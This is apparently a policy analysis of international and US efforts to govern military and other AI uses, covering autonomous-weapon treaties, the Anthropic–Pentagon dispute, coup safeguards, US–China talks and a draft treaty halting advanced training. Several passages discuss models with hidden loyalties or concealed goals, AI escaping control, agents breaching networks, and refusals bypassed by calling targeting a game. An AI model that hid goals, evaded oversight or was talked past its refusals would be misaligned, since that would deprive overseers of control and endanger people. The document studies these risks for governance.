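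The existing rules do not specify how much a commander must know before activating a weapon that chooses its own targets, how long the weapon may search, or how thoroughly it must be tested. Each army can answer these questions differently, and Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. States have added specific rules to general ones before. With the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, soldiers did not have to argue case by case about whether a laser caused unnecessary suffering.

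Accountability is also uncertain. War crimes usually require intent or something close to it. If a drone that passed its tests kills a family, the commander and the programmers may all have expected it to work. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack, but there might be no individual who is guilty. Precise duties to set limits and keep records would help, because a court could punish someone for ignoring them.

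Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A machine does not panic, seek revenge or get tired, and since it has no life to protect, an army can program it to wait when a target is unclear. This argument is plausible for the missile-defence gun, because few other things look like an incoming missile, but much less plausible for a weapon that must tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle or recognise that someone is surrendering.

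The comparison also needs evidence, and armies publish little about the errors of either soldiers or machines. A fair test would include soldiers assisted by software, because an army can use image recognition to warn a soldier about a doubtful target without letting the machine fire. A fault in a program can also affect every drone that runs it, whereas a tired soldier's mistake happens in one place. The September report dropped the word "reliable", although a government that expects its machines to do better than soldiers should have little to fear from having to show that they are reliable.

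### Inspecting software during a war

Rules on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, or checks on chemical plants, which they can enter with permission, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone chooses its own targets. A drone that a pilot controls may have the same camera, motor and processor as an autonomous one, and a software update can make it autonomous overnight. A definition based on capability makes the problem worse, since a government can say that the autonomous function exists but that its soldiers never use it.

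Inspecting a weapon's code would help only if weapons in the field ran the same version, and states will not hand over their code. Turkey stated that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data. A treaty could instead require armies to keep secure records of who activated a weapon, what limits it had and what it attacked. After a suspicious strike, investigators could compare these records with the wreckage and witnesses' accounts. A country at war would seldom open its records to an enemy or a neutral inspector, so the records would be more useful for prosecuting violations after a war than for preventing them during it.

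The weapons are also spreading before states have agreed on rules. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) cites reports that Russia and Ukraine are already testing fleets of autonomous drones against each other. One reason is jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot but doesn't stop a drone that can finish the attack alone. Public information doesn't always show what a human decided in a particular attack, so it is often unclear how much autonomy these drones have.

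Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, so a state whose army uses autonomous weapons does not necessarily reject every rule on them. Persuading such a state to give up an effective weapon while its enemy keeps using one would be much harder. During a war, states are more likely to accept limits on area, time and targets than a broad ban, because commanders also want to keep drones from attacking friendly troops. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to agree on before armies come to rely on them.

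### A treaty outside the convention

Supporters do not have to wait for Russia or the United States to agree. Governments frustrated by the need for consensus negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty outside the convention, and Human Rights Watch has suggested doing the same for autonomous weapons. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, and the 163 states that backed the October resolution would be far more than a majority.

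Such a treaty could contain the ICRC's ban in full because its opponents would have no veto, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one. Even so, the landmine treaty led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines and made the weapon less acceptable in other countries. States would have no comparable stockpile of autonomous weapons to destroy in public, because a software change can remove a drone's autonomy and another can restore it.

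Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty since December 2025, citing the threat from Russia. European governments that fear Russia may hesitate to renounce autonomous weapons that it is testing in Ukraine.

Some of the treaty's supporters oppose leaving the convention. South Africa wants binding negotiations but cautioned in September against moving them elsewhere, since separate forums could deepen the divisions. South Korea and Japan emphasised the need to include the major military powers. These countries have a reason to wait for the experts' recommendation in 2028. If the experts then propose a voluntary text or cannot agree, these countries will find it harder to argue that the convention can still produce a treaty.

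## Military and surveillance uses that threaten democratic government

A treaty on the law of war would do little to protect citizens from their own government, but soldiers and officials can stop abuses by refusing to take part in them. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within hours.

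*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could weaken the protection democracy gets from people who might refuse orders, by replacing those people. A security service that wanted to read every message sent by ten million people, at 50 messages a day each, would need 500,000 analysts each reading 1,000 a day. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989. A language model could read the same messages for about $5,000 a day, if each message took 100 tokens and a million tokens cost ten cents. Apart from the East German figure, these numbers are invented, and a cheap model would make many mistakes, but there would be no analysts to resign or talk to a journalist.

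Soldiers are harder to replace, because machines cannot yet occupy a city or search houses, and they need people to maintain them. Surveillance is therefore the more immediate danger. It was one of the two uses at issue in the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The military's terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most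 of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the law has not caught up with AI (Amodei, 2026). American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a whole population.

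Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might eventually be critical to national defence, but said that today's models were not reliable enough and that proper guardrails did not exist. He also supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

Both bans existed only as written terms. The district court found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. If officials had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

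### What the government demanded and did

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

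President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, before the deadline passed. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Officials continued to deal with the company. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. In April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

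Other developers gave the Pentagon more of what it wanted. Hegseth told Anthropic that his many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. But if such a clause only restates existing law, it does not address Amodei's objection that existing law permits too much. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff. After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

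### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, and each sent Anthropic to a different court.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
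| Effect | Blocks this designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two bans were in place. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

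The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives more weight to the military's need to know what its software will do. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work as needed. The majority found that Anthropic had lost its place as a supplier because it refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

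The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals she describes affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with an unnamed executive's remark to a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to that use. A careful buyer could reasonably look elsewhere because of these facts, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a weapon.

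Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

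Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

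The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The limits he describes are much broader than the two bans over which the talks broke down. The article also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

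### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a programme or cut off its money, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that is allowed to forbid a lawful use makes a small part of defence policy, and the next supplier's conditions may be worse. An owner with investments in China, for example, could refuse to let a model help defend Taiwan. A condition can also cause trouble in the middle of a war. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Amodei replies that the company never wanted a part in operational decisions.

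Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" covers everything Congress has not yet thought to forbid. Legislators wrote the rules on commercial data when an agency needed many analysts to make sense of what it bought, and the shortage of analysts put some limit on surveillance that the law did not. AI removes that limit, but the rules have not changed. The executive's own lawyers also decide first what is lawful, sometimes in secret opinions, so a court may not examine a surveillance programme for years.

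Recent evidence supports Amodei's point about the reliability of AI weapons. In February an American strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children, at a primary school in Minab, Iran. A wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military compound for years. In November the testing company Vals gave leading models public satellite images of the site. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The test was simplified, and it does not show that Claude was involved in the strike. But Bloomberg found that some personnel involved in the strike had relied too heavily on another company's AI system, so keeping a person in charge is not enough if that person trusts the system too much.

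The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. Both courts accept that a company can decline to sell for a purpose it thinks wrong, and that the government can then buy from someone else. The courts differ on whether the government may also label the company a security risk. If it may, a developer that sells to many military contractors will hesitate to refuse the government anything.

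One company's refusal did little to protect against abuse, though, because the Pentagon found other suppliers within hours. A refusal works only if most capable developers join it or Congress writes the same limits into law. A law would also answer the objection that nobody elected Amodei.

### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider coups by heads of government, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. They worry about AI systems built to obey whoever is in charge, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the strongest models. The safeguards they propose look different if the government is the threat and controls the people meant to check it.

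A hidden loyalty is a trained tendency to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. The report recommends that outside auditors examine a model's behaviour, training data and training code. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this by training a model to pursue a concealed goal and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only question the model failed.

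The Pentagon should want such audits too. By the time of the appeal, it said it feared that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model that the Pentagon's tests might miss. To the Pentagon, as the buyer, such limits would be a hidden loyalty. But a government that appoints the auditors can have them look for the company's hidden limits and ignore the government's own. It can also retrain a model after the audit. Auditors could detect this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the version they examined, if someone outside the executive had the right to check.

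Another safeguard is to train military systems to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. This would restore some of the check on government that is lost when AI replaces soldiers who might refuse to fire on protesters. However, the systems need a source for what the law is, and a government that controls its own legal advice can supply one that permits almost anything. Refusals are also easy to get around at present. In the Vals tests, models that at first declined to pick out targets often complied once the researchers described the battlefield as a game.

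The September ruling makes such refusals riskier to build. The majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the reason for excluding it and set the company's motives aside. A developer whose system refused an order that the Pentagon considered lawful could face the same designation. The military has a real concern, since a system that wrongly refuses a lawful order can get soldiers killed. Congress could reduce the conflict by listing a few acts, such as attacking a legislature or a court, that any military system must refuse regardless of current legal opinion.

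Davidson and his colleagues also want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no faction has them alone. Legislatures, courts and watchdogs could then use AI to examine how the executive uses it. The executive can cut off this access, though, as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, and a hostile government could invent a pretext for another such order. Legislatures and courts would be safer from this if they ran models on their own computers. Open weights would give journalists and opposition parties the same protection, but they also carry biological risks.

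The report recommends buying from several developers so that no single company can corrupt a whole army's software. This approach has a similar drawback. In February, having several suppliers let the Pentagon replace the one that refused.

The last proposal is closer oversight of military deployment, including a rule that no single person may direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. Armies already have a similar rule for nuclear weapons, which two people must act together to launch. Drone software could require approval from separate chains of command before more than a set number of drones operate inside the country. This safeguard depends on who may change the software. Oversight bodies within the executive branch offer little assurance, as Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within.

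Congress and the courts are harder to capture because the president cannot dismiss their members. Judge Lin ruled against a president on national security during a war, and the November elections gave the opposition control of both chambers. Safeguards that depend on these institutions can fail once a coup is under way, so they are mainly useful earlier, when plotters still need engineers, officers and contractors to take visible steps that somebody can report.

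### Bills on surveillance and the use of force

Congress has not put either of Anthropic's limits into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in January.

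Its limits would bind only the military, leaving the police and the Department of Homeland Security, which do most domestic surveillance, free to continue. An older law, the Posse Comitatus Act, restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce the law at home. It does not cover those agencies either, a president can override it under the Insurrection Act, and neither act mentions machines.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act addressed Amodei's main example, the purchase of personal data. It would have stopped agencies from buying information that they would otherwise need a court order to collect. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. A law of this kind would protect people whichever AI model an agency used.

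The yearly defence bill is the most promising way to pass such controls, because a president who wants military funding authorised finds it hard to veto. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) says both versions of this year's bill reflect an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version, for instance, restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. It is uncertain whether the final text will limit domestic surveillance or require human control of force.

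Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have said they will investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools in the new Congress. Democrats can demand documents and testimony with a simple majority, but they could not override a veto of a separate law on their own.

### Deception in elections

A would-be ruler can also try to win power by deceiving voters. More than half of American states restrict deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in election campaigns or require labels on them, and the EU's AI Act also contains labelling duties. Such laws face legal limits in the United States, where a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes in 2025 on free-speech grounds. Deepfakes may also be a smaller problem than persuasive chatbots. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford,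 reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating is different from changing a vote, and study participants are more attentive than most voters. But a chatbot that admitted to being a machine and said only true things could win over any number of voters without breaking a deepfake ban or a labelling rule. Rules on who pays for such chatbots, and public records of what they tell different voters, would address this kind of persuasion more directly and restrict less speech than a ban.

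## Agreements between the United States and China, and proposals for a treaty

Congress and the courts can restrain an American president, but limiting what China builds requires China's agreement. So far the two governments have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, planned a channel for reporting AI incidents, and held a dialogue with few published results. Outside experts have proposed much more, including a treaty to stop the training of more advanced models worldwide.

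### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement is a political promise, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

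The promise covers only the decision itself. A president makes that decision using data from satellites and radars, and chooses among targets that planners have prepared. A country could hand the warning and targeting work to AI and still keep its promise, as long as a person gave the final order. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely detected five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If an AI system had combined all the data into one confident warning, a leader with a few minutes to decide would have had little basis for overruling it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went further than the 2024 statement by promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

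Neither country can check whether the other keeps the promise, because inspectors would have to examine command software and procedures. Both militaries guard these closely, since an enemy who understood them could try to block a retaliatory strike. Verification matters less here than for most limits, because leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want some automation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that situation.

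Later measures have added little that is binding. Congress included a statement of policy in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it set no penalty. Senator Slotkin's bill would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, but Congress has not passed it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which covers more than the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

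### The incident channel and the dialogue

The first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control, but the Chinese delegation considered this risk almost theoretical and raised export controls instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

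After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council described the same arrangements but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

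In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This has already happened to third countries. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials see an attack from American servers and may think the US government ordered it. Through the channel, US officials could tell them which company's system was responsible, when the company shut it down and how the hospital can remove what the system left behind. Chinese officials could then check whether the attack had stopped, though they could not be sure it was an accident.

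Triolo adds that both governments would first need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The United States has such laws only at state level, so unless the company volunteered the information, the federal government could learn of an incident too late to warn anyone.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries would also exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent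 says*, The Straits Times).

Only Bessent has described this agreement in any detail. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi calls for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention military decisions. Bessent's wording is also vague, since he did not define a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour would count as "involved" in each decision. As he announced the agreement, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

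Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". By early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue or announced that the incident channel was working.

### DNA screening as a first subject

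Some analysts think the two countries should start with the companies that make synthetic DNA. ChinaTalk proposes that the talks cover the screening of orders. About a third of the world's suppliers are in China, so a buyer whom American companies turn away may find a supplier there that does not screen orders.

ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" from "demonstrated" cooperation. Contingent cooperation works only if both sides act together. In arms control, for example, a country that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each country does something it wants to do anyway and gives the other evidence that it has done so. For example, a Chinese screening rule would make China safer even if the United States did nothing, because an outbreak caused by someone in China would probably hit China first.

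China has its own reasons to adopt such a rule. Xi does not want another pandemic to begin there. Chinese developers publish the weights of many capable models, often with weak safeguards, so China depends more than the United States on checks when a design is made into physical DNA. Its government already verifies the identity of most of its population, which would make domestic customers easier to check. The United States would benefit because fewer foreign suppliers would fill orders that American ones refuse.

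Requiring DNA synthesis companies in both countries to screen orders looks manageable. According to ChinaTalk, companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already do so voluntarily, including the Chinese suppliers BGI and GenScript. The rest are probably mostly small. The requirement would mainly burden those companies and would not slow AI development in either country.

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which grew out of a dialogue among Chinese, American and other specialists, asks governments to set screening policies for DNA suppliers, their customers and makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers. Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have endorsed the recommendations.

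One obstacle is that the American rule of November 2026 covers only buyers with federal research money, so Washington would be asking Beijing for a wider rule than its own. Each government has also publicly questioned whether the other obeys the Biological Weapons Convention, and neither will want to reveal which dangerous sequences its software misses. They could avoid revealing this by publishing only the share of their suppliers that pass realistic test orders. Neither government's public description of the dialogue mentions DNA screening.

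### A draft treaty to halt advanced training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, has drafted a far more ambitious agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks. Their main fear is that such a system would escape human control and kill everyone. They say a halt would also reduce the risk of misuse, so people who do not share that fear might still support it.

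| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

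The ban's threshold for training computation is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. The ban would have stopped the open model Kimi K2.5, which used nearly six times the permitted amount. Among biological design tools, AlphaFold 3 would have needed approval, but RFdiffusion would not.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could practically train a banned model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. But they would reach 10²² in about 18 days, so a small group could secretly carry out training that the draft is meant to monitor.

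Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose that governments combine sales records, compulsory reports from owners, data on electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers, and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would initially have constant physical access to the monitored data centres, to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of these inspections.

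The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then in a little over four years a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh. The coalition would therefore ban research on better general-purpose models but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the banned research, so governments could watch for it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. But a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips, and a government that wants the results can protect the researchers.

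The United States and China would form the first Executive Council. It would approve surprise inspections and could act only if its members agreed, which seems to let either government block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still use satellites and spies to watch the other. The response to a breach would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could take other action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. The threat of such action might stop a small country, but taking it against the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. The agreement would last between these two countries only as long as each preferred it to a race.

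The treaty would do little about misuse that is already possible. People could keep running today's models, including those with published weights, and governments could keep using them for surveillance. The draft would also give governments control over large collections of chips and a reason to keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues recognise that this could help an authoritarian government, but think a race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

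### Red lines and an agency for AI

Other proposals would prohibit only a few specific actions by AI systems. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on five of these "red lines", which cover, among other things, AI systems that help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or copy themselves without permission. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Governments do not appear to have done so.

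Governments could accept red lines fairly easily, because hardly anyone openly wants to cross them. They would find it harder to agree on whether a model had crossed one. A ban on giving serious help with biological weapons depends on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it, and even the largest laboratory trial could not measure that precisely. The number of operations used to train a model is much easier to measure and limit, but it is a weaker indicator of danger.

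An international agency could run the tests and inspections. OpenAI's leaders proposed one in 2023, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. States declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. If material is missing, the agency can report the case to the UN Security Council.

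AI chips are similar to nuclear material in some ways, because few companies can make them and large numbers are hard to hide. Model weights differ from nuclear material because anyone who has them can copy them in minutes, and a stolen copy leaves the original in place. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. Fuel for most power reactors is enriched to less than 5%, while weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. No comparable measurement distinguishes a model that helps vaccine developers from one that helps a poisoner.

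The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also easier for the strongest countries to accept, because it let five states, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons while other members gave up the right to acquire them. A halt to advanced AI would have to restrict the two countries leading in AI first. Scher and colleagues, who modelled parts of their draft on that treaty, note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Countries have so far survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think humanity might not survive one secret superintelligence project.

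### What each side would have to observe

| Promise | What outsiders would need to see | How well they could check |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on nuclear use | Secret command software and procedures | Hardly at all |
| Suppliers screen DNA orders | Order records and responses to test orders | Fairly well |
| Nobody trains above a set limit | Data centres and what their chips are doing | Well at large sites, if inspectors can enter |
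| No model has a banned ability | The model itself, in the version people use | Poorly without the developer's help |

An outside body could test a supplier by placing orders under different names and counting how many the supplier caught, without entering a military site or seeing anyone's research. The supplier could falsify its order records, but it would not know which customers were testers. The testers would need the government's permission, because the police could not otherwise tell a test from a real dangerous order.

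A large data centre is hard to hide. Ten thousand H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, use about 14 megawatts, and satellite images can show the building and its power lines. The images cannot show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside to find out. Sixteen H100s use only about 20 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary server room. A country that wanted to cheat on a treaty could scatter its chips among many such rooms, though linking them for one large training run would be slow and difficult.

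As with the code of autonomous weapons, inspectors could not be sure that the model they tested was the one in use unless they had access to the computers running it. Software is also harder to inspect than order records or data centres because the owner would worry that inspectors might steal the model.

### Whether rivals will accept limits

A government that expects AI to decide future wars has a strong reason to refuse a ban on larger models. Such a ban would take away the United States' lead and might keep China in second place. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The United States issued new restrictions on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which will not have changed their minds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.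 He thinks the two countries may not be able to achieve much more than the modest results of the September summit.

American politics is another obstacle. Aalok Mehta, a specialist in AI policy, said in May that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. An analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* says Trump's losses in the November elections have also reduced his ability to deliver what he promises. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

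The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The convention had no inspectors to find it, and Soviet leaders thought they would gain from cheating. A secret AI project might seem even more valuable, and there would be no pathogen that could escape and reveal it.

Rivals have limited dangerous weapons before without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and later agreed to limit their missiles, which each side could count by satellite. They accepted these limits while remaining enemies, because both would have lost a nuclear war and each could detect serious cheating.

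Fear can also change a government's position quickly. After more than a year of indifference, the Trump administration took up talks with China within weeks of learning what Mythos could do. China's leaders try to control everything that might challenge the Communist Party, so they also have reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. A lead in AI would not protect either country if a terrorist released an engineered virus.

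The Soviet cases suggest that shared danger is enough for an agreement when neither side gains much by cheating, or when each can catch the other. Neither government would gain much by cheating on DNA screening or accident warnings, so the two could begin both without waiting for trust. A country that secretly broke a ban on advanced AI training could gain a great deal, so the ban would need inspectors inside American and Chinese data centres, and neither government has offered to allow them.
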